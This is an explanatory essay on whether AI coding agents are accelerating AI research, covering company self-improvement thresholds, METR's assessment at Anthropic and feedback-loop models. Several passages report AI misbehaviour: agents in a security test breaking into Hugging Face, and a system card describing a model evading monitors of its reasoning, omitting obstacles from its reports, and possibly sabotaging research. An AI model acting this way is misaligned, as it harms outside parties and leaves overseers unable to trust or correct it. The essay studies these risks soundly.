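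Much of their evidence concerns layoffs. Lichtenberg had countered Sacks's post with a survey in which employers linked nearly half of a spike in job cuts to AI and "technological updates" (Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*). Narayanan and Kapoor think such explanations are often excuses. The social media company Snap gave AI as the main reason for cutting about 1,000 jobs, but an activist investor had been demanding savings. New York requires companies to tick a box on their mass-layoff notices if AI was a cause. More than 160 companies filed notices in the first year, and none ticked it. By late May 2026, only the coffee company Nespresso had, and its cuts accounted for 46 of roughly 25,000 laid-off workers. Companies may have reasons to leave the box empty, so the true share could be higher.

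AI can affect employment without causing layoffs. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research by Federal Reserve economists, who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. If that continued for ten years, there would be about a quarter fewer jobs than otherwise, without anyone being laid off. The study leaves out self-employed people, so some of the missing engineers may have started businesses.

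Cheaper software could also create work for engineers. Suppose AI halves the engineering time each program takes. Engineers would have 25% less work if customers ordered one and a half times as many programs, but 50% more if customers ordered three times as many. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to grow strongly because nearly all office work can use more software. That is plausible, but the slower hiring suggests that demand has not yet grown enough to offset the time saved.

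Their account of daily work fits the trials better than the sceptics' or the accelerationists'. They cite SWE-chat, a collection of developers' sessions with agents, in which only 44% of the agents' code ended up in the changes developers saved. Code that people accepted with little supervision introduced security flaws at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. The developers volunteered their records, so they may not be typical. Supervision is also tiring, and the programmer Simon Willison says it leaves him mentally exhausted by 11 in the morning.

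In September 2026 Narayanan wrote that AI was writing nearly all the code at many companies, but that they were releasing software moderately faster and it was unclear whether users were better off. He expects AI research to go the same way, with people doing the work between tasks that nobody can specify precisely. To test this, he, Kapoor and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished AI papers, six days, and thousands of dollars to spend on models and computing. The original researchers rejected both resulting papers, according to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. The agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and left over half their budget for model use unspent. But there were only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. The team also acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting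 an intelligence explosion.

Safety advocates have a good reply to the claim that slow adoption leaves time to react. An AI company can use a new model in its own research long before a bank or hospital adopts it, so the usual delays offer little protection. Harm can also come before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Robert Wright, Shapira's co-host, attributes the public's growing concern mostly to that incident. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that running agents in a test is already a form of deployment, and that better safeguards could have contained the agents. If so, governments and companies have to start controlling deployment inside the laboratory.

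Narayanan partly accepts this. The 2025 guide said the framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) says it holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, and gives recursive self-improvement as an example. He is not very worried about this, because he thinks outside bottlenecks would still slow progress. But he now believes people could lose control if AI ran the whole research process without them, and he thinks regulating that closed loop would be better than limiting computing power.

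## Why do others read coding progress as the first step toward automated AI research?

Because AI researchers do much of their work in code, many safety advocates expect coding agents to help build their own successors. Their argument has four steps:

1. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments.
2. Agents that code well can take over much of this work.
3. Faster research produces better models.
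4. Better models take over more of the research, so the next ones arrive sooner still.

If AI keeps repeating this loop, the result is recursive self-improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, and Eliezer Yudkowsky later made it a central concern of AI safety, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives a current version. If recent trends hold, agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade, and some economic models predict that many years of progress could then take months.

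### What each step needs

For coding agents to speed up research a lot, coding and running experiments have to take up a large share of research time. By the bottleneck formula, if they take up half of that time and agents do them instantly, research becomes at most twice as fast.

The agents' skill also has to carry over from benchmark tasks to research code, which often has no tests that would reveal a mistake. A training program with a bug may finish without an error message and produce a slightly worse model.

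The argument also depends on faster work leading to better models. If agents can write 50 experiments a day but the laboratory has the computing power to run only five, most of the extra code is useless.

Finally, each better model has to speed up research enough to offset the growing difficulty of the remaining problems. Otherwise progress slows even if AI does all the work.

The argument could be partly right. If agents took over only the coding, AI progress might settle at a faster pace rather than keep accelerating.

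### Where the danger comes in

Safety advocates fear that people will have too little time to respond to new risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes a speed-up in which progress like that from the company's o1 model to o3 takes four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If a government's testers needed ten weeks to study a new model, they would finish halfway to the next generation at the 2024 pace, but at the faster pace two newer generations would already exist.

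They also fear losing control of the research itself. OpenAI described how this might happen in its November 2026 system card, a report on the abilities and risks of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company warned that a model could alter test results, generate unsuitable training data, plant security flaws in research software or mislead researchers about their experiments. Each act might look like ordinary work, but together they could weaken the safety measures for later models.

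The same card reported that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than its predecessor at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests. It was also more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These findings suggest that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less reliable way to catch sabotage, but they don't show that the model is inclined to sabotage anything. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explained that similar findings about the earlier model came largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade the monitors.

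A model that writes most of a laboratory's code could corrupt its research by planting a flaw in that code, even if research had sped up by only a fifth.

### Coding tests as an early warning

This view of coding was already influencing company policy in 2024. When OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified that August, it was tracking a risk category called Model Autonomy, and the ability to do software engineering unaided was a key part of the category's Medium level. The scores customers used to judge a model's usefulness therefore also helped OpenAI assess how dangerous the model might be.

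OpenAI warned that SWE-bench covered only a narrow part of that level. It also noted that GPT-4's score on an easier subset of the test ranged from 2.7% to 28.3%, depending on the scaffold. A better scaffold could therefore raise a model's score about tenfold after its release, without any change to the model. OpenAI concluded that it had to keep testing models as scaffolds improved.

Anthropic was also measuring autonomy by task length before METR published its time horizon chart. In October 2024, it described testing its models on a benchmark of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours (Anthropic, 2026). METR had introduced the idea of company policies with danger thresholds the year before. By the time METR published *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, twelve AI developers had published such policies.

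In April 2025, OpenAI dropped the low and medium levels from its policy, as Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported, and split Model Autonomy into three parts. Self-improvement became one of the company's three main tracked risks, alongside biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI reasoned that a rapid acceleration in AI abilities would be hard to track and that its harms might be impossible to undo. The other two parts, acting for long periods without direction and surviving without human help, became subjects for further research.

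### The thresholds today

The three leading American developers define their thresholds by a model's effect on AI research, so a model can't cross one on coding scores alone. The definitions below come from OpenAI's 2025 framework, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026, also covering Google DeepMind), and Anthropic's notes on its policy.

| Company | Threshold | What the AI has to do |
|---|---|---|
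| OpenAI | High | Help every researcher as much as a very capable mid-career research engineer would, compared with 2024 |
| OpenAI | Critical | Fully automate AI research, or produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months |
| Google | Acceleration level 1 | Make AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |
| Google | Automation level 1 | Do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost |
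| Anthropic | AI R&D | Double the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities |

OpenAI's High level is the closest to coding because research engineers mostly write code. Anthropic once had a similar level for AI that could fully automate entry-level research work. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached that level, but said that ruling this out was becoming hard and required more subjective judgement than it would like.

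Two months later Anthropic clarified that its newer threshold meant doubling the rate of AI progress, not the productivity of its researchers. If researchers write twice as many experiments but have no more chips to run them on, the rate of progress will probably not double. The threshold is therefore harder to reach than doubled productivity. Even so, Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected of future models.

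Coding enters mainly through the tests. OpenAI uses five to judge self-improvement:

- **Debugging:** find the cause of 41 real faults in OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to solve.
- **Chip programs:** make calculations run faster on OpenAI's own hardware.
- **Training from scratch:** cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set standard.
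- **Further training:** improve an existing model on a given benchmark in five hours, using one processor.
- **Machine-learning competitions:** solve 72 problems that involve building and training models.

These tests are closer to research than SWE-bench is, and they replaced an older one, Monorepo-Bench, that was becoming saturated. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 78.05% on debugging, or 32 of the 41 faults, but OpenAI still placed it below the High level. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra became OpenAI's first release at that level, while GPT-6.2 Sol stayed below it, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) also reports.

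Most of these tests still set a goal that a program can check. In the training test, for example, the score is the percentage by which the agent cuts the original training time, and the best human solution scores 72.38%. OpenAI cautions that success on such a small model doesn't show that an agent could plan and run the training of a leading one.

Google avoids some of this problem by also considering how much AI has sped up its own research, which is more direct evidence but hard for outsiders to check. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 listed outside evaluators for biological and cyber risks but none for self-improvement. It also objects that OpenAI never defines a "superhuman research-scientist agent", one of the two signs of its Critical level. Both objections are fair, because a company that profits from continuing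 shouldn't be the only judge of whether it has to stop.

Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a company. If a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the company to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The same rule applied to cyberattacks, but when GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in that category, OpenAI strengthened its safeguards and released the model. Google recommends stricter security against theft, since anyone who stole a model that automates research could soon have far more powerful ones. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to pause if its models far outstripped safety research. An executive said stopping alone made little sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

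### The superhuman coder

The best-known account of how coding progress could lead to automated AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. One co-author, Scott Alexander, summarised it in *Introducing AI 2027* on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In the scenario, agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially.

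The turning point is the superhuman coder, which *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders* defines as an AI system that can do any coding task that the leading company's best engineer does, "while being much faster and cheaper". At that stage, people still choose what to research. The team's forecast includes three further milestones and estimates how much each would speed up the search for better AI methods, compared with people working alone.

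| Milestone | What the AI can do | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | All the coding, much faster and cheaper | 5 times |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Everything the best human AI researcher does, including choosing experiments | 25 times |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research far better than any person's | 250 times |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task far better than any person | 2,000 times |

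At five times the speed, a year of research takes about ten weeks. At 250 times, it takes a day and a half.

By the bottleneck formula, even infinitely fast coding can produce the estimated fivefold speedup in research only if coding makes up at least 80% of the work. If its share is smaller, faster coding also has to improve the rest of the research, for example by letting people check their ideas more thoroughly before they use computing power to test them.

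AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* uses two methods to estimate when a superhuman coder might arrive. The first extends METR's time horizon trend, so it has the same weakness as METR's chart, whose tasks are tidier than real work. The second starts from the point when AI masters RE-Bench, METR's set of AI research problems, and adds time for the remaining gaps between the benchmark and a real job. Both methods gave a substantial chance of a superhuman coder in 2027, though the forecasters have since revised their dates. The forecast assumes no deliberate slowdown, no large catastrophe and no serious disruption to supplies.

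*Superhuman Coding in AI 2027*, a critique of the forecast, argues that even a narrow coding project needs more than coding. A team of agents asked to make one calculation run faster has to choose an approach, divide the work and combine the results. This is a good objection to the idea that a long time horizon is enough to make an AI a superhuman coder, because METR's tasks involve no teamwork. It is a weaker objection to the second method, which allows time for closing such gaps, although forecasters still have to guess how much time that will take.

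The AI 2027 story is one possible path among many. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an interview with one of the co-authors, gives the team's probability as "maybe 10% or 20%" for one detail, the goal the AI ends up with. A different goal would change the ending but would not affect the argument that coding agents speed up research.

### A model of the feedback

Economists have a simple way to model whether such a loop speeds up or dies out. Let $R$ be all the research done so far, and let $A$ be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work AI can do on a fixed set of chips. In suitable units:

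$$A = R^{r}$$

The key parameter, $r$, is the number of times efficiency doubles when total research doubles. Now suppose that AI does all the research and the number of chips stays the same. The research done each month is then proportional to efficiency:

$$\frac{dR}{dt} = kA$$

Here $k$ is a constant that sets the starting speed. Each doubling of total research requires twice as much new research as the one before. But after each doubling, the AI works $2^{r}$ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes $2/2^{r}$, or $2^{1-r}$, times as long as the previous one. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes 12 months.

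| $r$ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 14.8 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 | 9.1 | 7.9 |
| 2 | 12 months | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |

If $r$ is above 1, each round is shorter than the last and progress accelerates. If it is below 1, the AI keeps improving, but more and more slowly. At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a steady exponential rate. With $r$ at 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in two years, which is impossible, so $r$ would have to fall as the software approached physical limits.

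Nobody knows whether the true value is above or below 1. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 in a 2025 version of this model, with a central value of 1.2. Naam's estimate is less favourable to a runaway, putting the feedback at five to ten times too weak to sustain itself. But the model assumes that AI does all of the research, and people still do much of it today.

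### Is there enough computing power?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, is among those who expect shortages of data and computing power to hold back self-improvement, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. The model above leaves this problem out. To include it, let $C$ be the computing power available for experiments, and let $a$, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of researchers' work compared with experiments:

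$$\frac{dR}{dt} = kA^{a}C^{1-a}$$

If $C$ stays fixed, each doubling takes $2^{1-ar}$ times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates only if $ar$ is above 1. If work and experiments matter equally, $a$ is one half and $r$ has to be above 2. At an $r$ of 1.2, this moderate dependence on experiments is enough to turn acceleration into a slowdown. Each doubling takes 32% longer than the last, whereas it would take 13% less time if experiments didn't matter ($a = 1$).

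Others reply that better AI also gets more out of the same chips. OpenAI treats debugging as a key skill partly because faulty experiments waste computing power. If an agent makes an experiment's calculations run twice as fast, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments. If every gain in efficiency reduced the computing power that experiments need by the same proportion, the shortage would disappear from the model and the original condition would apply again.

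Some experiments can't shrink this way. A method that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so a company has to test it at close to full size before relying on it. Companies can buy more chips, but factories and power stations take years to build, however quickly agents write code. Computing power therefore seems more likely to limit the loop's speed than to stop AI from speeding up research.

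### Can tests train research judgement?

Automatic marking helped coding agents improve quickly, but no program can mark the choice of a research question, since it may take months to learn whether the choice was right. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that many observers see a large gap between agents that code to order and agents that manage a whole research effort. One of them, Arun Rao of UCLA, expects closing that gap to take longer than Anthropic does. Narayanan and Kapoor's test of open-ended research and Epoch AI's trials on its own work both support this view.

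Safety advocates reply that the superhuman coder doesn't need research judgement, because people supply it. Ten good researchers with thousands of fast agents could test far more ideas than they can now. Their second reply is that parts of AI research produce scores, such as how long a model takes to train or how well it predicts text. Developers can use those scores to train agents, just as they use software tests.

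The first reply depends on computing power. An agent can make up for poor judgement by trying 100 ideas where a good researcher would try five, but only if the laboratory can run 100 experiments. The second reply applies best to improving known methods. An agent can learn from scores to train a model faster, but it may not learn to notice when the whole approach is mistaken.

### Do discoveries get too hard to find?

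Researchers usually find the easiest improvements first. If later ones become harder faster than AI gets better at finding them, $r$ is below 1 and the loop slows down. Past progress doesn't refute this, because AI companies kept adding people and chips while the problems got harder.

Safety advocates can answer that a slowing loop may still be dangerous. If $r$ is 0.7 and AI replaces the human researchers, starting out with ten times as much research per month as they did, the first five doublings of total research would take nine and a half months instead of nearly eight years, and efficiency would rise about 11-fold. Progress would be slowing the whole time, but governments and companies would have less than ten months to adapt.

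Whether people will have enough time therefore depends on the size of the first jump as well as on whether $r$ is above 1. That jump's size depends on how much of the research AI can take over and how many experiments the company can run.

### Those who want the loop to continue

People can accept this argument without being safety advocates. A machine that improves itself would do what beff's founding text for e/acc calls for. Prakash Narayanan, the former e/acc member, expects such machines soon and does not fear them. People with this view hope that automated research will bring cures and cheaper energy sooner, and they trust competition to prevent any one system from taking control.

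Some companies are openly working toward automated AI research. The Japanese research organisation Sakana AI has set up a laboratory for self-improving AI, and startups with similar aims have raised very large sums early on. OpenAI has reported "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its systems. Its safety framework lists gaining useful abilities sooner as a benefit of self-improvement, but also lists new problems for human control.

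Anthropic has described three possible futures: AI remains less capable than the best human engineers, it keeps accelerating the work while people control the research, or it learns to improve itself. Anthropic considers the second future the most likely. It has also revived the idea of a temporary global pause in AI research, without calling for all research to stop.

DeepLearning.AI's article rejects a pause and calls for fundamental technology to improve as quickly as possible, but it describes self-improvement as distant. Its case for speed is easier to defend while people still direct the research. An accelerationist who expects AI to soon take over the research needs a further argument, because competition between companies can't keep people in control of the work if every competitor has handed it to AI.

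## Has better coding sped up AI research so far?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all released data about AI's effect on their own research. Some figures count what goes into the work, such as lines of code and hours of agent time. Others give the share of research tasks that agents complete. Only measurements of the resulting models can show directly that research has sped up, and little of that evidence is public.

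### Code and agent time

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude wrote about 80% of the company's code. That share does not measure how fast the research went. If engineers produced the same amount of code as before and spent the time Claude saved them on checking its work, they would finish no sooner.

The amount of code is slightly more informative. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher who helped introduce the time horizon, used this figure to estimate how much more each researcher gets done (Kwa 2026). Coding is only part of the job, so eight times the code does not mean eight times the research. But every model Kwa tried implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's output.

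A simple formula of this type shows why. Let $K$ be the amount of code and $W$ all the other work, and suppose the two matter equally:

$$\text{research output} = K^{1/2} \times W^{1/2}$$

If $K$ rises eightfold and $W$ stays the same, output rises by the square root of eight, or about 2.8 times.

Kwa assumes that each line of code is as good and as concise as before, which is doubtful. If half the new lines were padding, the real increase in code would be fourfold and output would only double. In the GitHub study by Demirer and colleagues, agents raised the amount of code far more than the number of software releases, which is a stronger reason for caution. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

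According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, agents in the company's research division were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday by mid-August. Fortune (2026) described this as more than three days of "research output", but running time is an input to research. An agent that runs all night and produces nothing usable adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug in the same time.

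By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent time a day at list prices, about four times as much as in mid-August.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the headcount answer implies that six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, so each person is about 1.7 times as productive. But nobody had to make the trade, and developers have overestimated AI's help before.

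Fewer researchers at OpenAI now ask one another for technical help, which is a modest sign of faster research. Attendance fell at the sessions where several teams helped colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Agents have probably removed a source of delay there. Researchers also ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they had much more computing power too. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to lag behind these measures, because the tasks that agents can't do will take up a growing share of the time.

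### Research tasks inside OpenAI

In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents completed researchers' tasks without help. It grouped the tasks by how long they would have taken a person.

| Length of task for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These are requests that researchers made in the course of their work, so the data avoid the main complaint about benchmarks, that the tasks are too tidy. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. OpenAI's post and iXBT's report give these rates:

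| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Inference and serving code runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. Its place at the bottom is surprising, since these agents are best known for writing code. One likely reason is that serving code has to be correct and fast on a very large system, whereas an agent can monitor a training run by noticing when something goes wrong. Skill at benchmark programming evidently doesn't transfer equally to all other kinds of programming.

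OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the doubling from 23% to 46% may not all come from better agents. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% on monitoring tasks and 25% on serving-code tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 40% of requests and serving code makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 30% to 47% without any improvement in the agents.

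The real change was surely less extreme. But OpenAI's September data showed especially large increases in monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Researchers were also delegating more high-level and longer tasks, which would tend to lower the success rate. Comparing tasks of similar length partly corrects for these shifts, though a two-hour monitoring job can be much easier or harder than a two-hour coding job.

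There is also some doubt about the marking. In September, OpenAI used an AI system to sort the sessions, estimate how long each task would take a person and judge whether the agent had succeeded. OpenAI left out cases with no clear result. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to fix. An automatic judge could miss some of these mistakes.

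When OpenAI asked its specialists who deserved credit for the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, they mostly credited humans, iXBT reports. Researchers in safety and in post-training, the later stage that shapes a model's behaviour, credited people with all the main ideas. Those working on pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, said they had developed some solutions together with OpenAI's Codex agent. One of them said the agent had suggested important ideas. Another believed they were still better than the agent at judging which ideas deserved attention, but doubted this would last long.

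### Two hours or 16 minutes?

The same data look much less impressive when agents are held to a higher success rate. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam estimates that agents at OpenAI succeed 80% of the time only on tasks that would take a person about 16 minutes. Google DeepMind published a similar chart when it released Gemini 4 Argon, and Naam reads its 80% level as about nine minutes. That chart covers a single period, so it can't show whether Google's agents are improving.

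The 16-minute estimate is compatible with a 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours. METR's time horizon formula roughly connects the two, if 170 minutes stands for the shorter group of tasks and 339 minutes for the longer one:

- In October the odds of success were 0.46/0.54, or 0.85, on the shorter tasks and 0.35/0.65, or 0.54, on the longer ones.
- Doubling the length therefore multiplied the odds by 0.63, which gives a slope, β, of about 0.66.
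- The 50% horizon is then 170 × 0.85^(1/0.66), or about 133 minutes.
- The 80% horizon is 133 × (1/4)^(1/0.66), or about 16 minutes.

The exact match with Naam is partly luck. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools, and this calculation extends a curve from two points far below the range they cover. Repeating it for March still suggests why people draw such different conclusions from the data:

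| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 min | 133 min | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 min | 16 min | 1.3 times |

The horizon at a 50% success rate doubled about every five months, not far from the 3.6 months on METR's latest chart, but the horizon at 80% hardly grew. Naam also finds that the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts had implied. METR expected horizons at different success rates to grow at similar speeds. They apparently have not done so on OpenAI's real work, although a change in the tasks could have produced the same pattern.

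Naam extends METR's trend to estimate a task length of nearly nine hours, 33 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. For Google, the gap is 41-fold. Some of the gap arises because METR timed newcomers to each project, and Naam accepts that an expert may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that still leaves at least a threefold gap at OpenAI, probably because real requests are vaguer and harder to check than METR's tasks.

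His figures are good evidence that a researcher can't safely leave most work to an agent. They are weaker evidence about how much agents speed up research, because a researcher running four agents can discard the failures.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Neither OpenAI's task data nor Naam's estimates measure how fast the models themselves improve. METR tried to measure this at Anthropic and published its findings on November 5, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at the company from August 12 to October 29, and their combined effort equaled that of two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and saw data on computing power, staff numbers and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment, though it used free access to Anthropic's models for the work.

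The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on this index had been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable calculations gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic had earlier reported a 1.7-fold acceleration with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to the inclusion of unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of these models finished training between July and October.

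Overall, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that the METR team had not expected a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the team's expectations biased the finding.

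METR then guessed that about 80% of the change came from AI. By that estimate, if Anthropic was moving at twice its old speed, it would have reached only 1.2 times its old speed without AI. METR is confident that the computing power Anthropic uses to train models had not started growing any faster than before. Rodriguez adds in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

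Rodriguez also points out that progress sped up in October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code alone for hours. This timing is weaker support than it seems, because METR itself thinks other causes played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution grew later.

**The staff's own estimates were much higher.** In informal Slack polls, employees using the newest internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure they had given for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because employees put little effort into their answers and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's overall speed.

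A 12-fold gain for individuals could be consistent with a doubling for the company. By the bottleneck formula, if AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest alone, the whole process would go twice as fast. But the developers in the slowdown trial misjudged even a 20% change, so the polls don't show that anything went 12 times as fast.

**People still led the research.** Staff told METR that AI was helping mainly as an assistant, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more by itself. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, summarised METR's view that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own (ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026)). By Anthropic's count, Claude was doing about a quarter of the company's research work from start to finish by August, under human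 supervision, up from almost none earlier in the year.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could speed up other developers. McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show competitors how to achieve it. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress.

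McCandlish's argument is reasonable for technical methods, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement for the most important step, concluding that AI caused the faster progress. METR acknowledges that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even a full version might not have settled the question.

METR also looked for shortages of computing power, data or ideas that might stop the acceleration within 12 months and found no significant ones. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and it changed its mind about such shortages several times as it learned more.

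### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at double the usual rate of AI progress. In its public risk report in August, the company put the speedup from AI at less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less certain private version of the report. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the main indicators in the private version.

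The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number. METR argued that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold, which was meant as an early warning.

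On November 10, Anthropic announced in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had now met the threshold. It based this on what it expected of future models and on its overall rate of progress. It did not claim to have observed the required speedup from current models. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and it adds little independent evidence that AI has already doubled the pace.

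The declaration still has practical consequences. Rodriguez explains that, by the time it reached this point, Anthropic had planned to make its models much harder to steal and to monitor all AI activity in its research. In the filing, the company said only that it was evaluating the implications.

### Could more spending explain the gain?

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano offer another explanation. According to Naam's summary of their analysis, faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to account for much of the acceleration, and it is still unclear how much came from AI.

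Suppose a laboratory's index rises seven points each time it doubles its research inputs. If it doubles them once a year, it gains seven points a year. If it starts doubling them twice a year, it gains 14 points a year and progresses twice as fast, even though it is no better at turning inputs into results.

METR's finding about training compute rules out one version of this explanation, but laboratories also pay for staff, data, compute for experiments, and agents. At October's rate, the median OpenAI researcher would use about $600,000 of agent time over 250 working days at list prices. If the economists' inputs include that money, they and METR could partly be describing the same cause, since METR credits the agents and the economists credit the budget that pays for them.

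The philosopher Toby Ord focuses on the index itself. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such an increase usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Allowing for that jump, Ord reads the scores as showing progress only 1.4 times as fast. This doesn't necessarily conflict with METR's finding, because a company's training compute can grow in large steps and still follow its long-term trend.

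METR's estimate of 1.9, which includes the newest unreleased models, is higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had reported without them. This is some evidence against Ord's reading, because if Mythos was a one-off, later models should have fallen back towards the old trend. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the test scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic let it publish. That may be true, but readers can't check it.

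Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. When METR included every developer's models, the acceleration fell to 1.4, which matches Ord's figure but comes from a different calculation. The drop could mean that Anthropic started from behind, or that other companies had tuned their models more closely to the tests, which would make Anthropic's progress look smaller by comparison. Karthik Tadepalli, an economist, examined public data expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but ended up convinced by it.

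OpenAI's results fit the lower figure better. Leading models have gained 16.4 points a year on OpenAI's version of the index since August 2025, according to iXBT, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's figure is only 17% higher, even though its researchers use agents heavily. The comparison understates any recent acceleration, because the two periods overlap and the two indexes differ. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon, so the horizon doubles every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4 points a year.

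All these indexes depend mainly on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to check. The index could also understate progress. According to Rodriguez, METR observed that mathematics scores had not started rising much faster even while AI was solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

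### Choosing the right experiment

If people choose the experiments and agents only carry them out, a shortage of good ideas will eventually limit the gains from faster coding. Tests of whether AI can also choose the experiments have given conflicting results.

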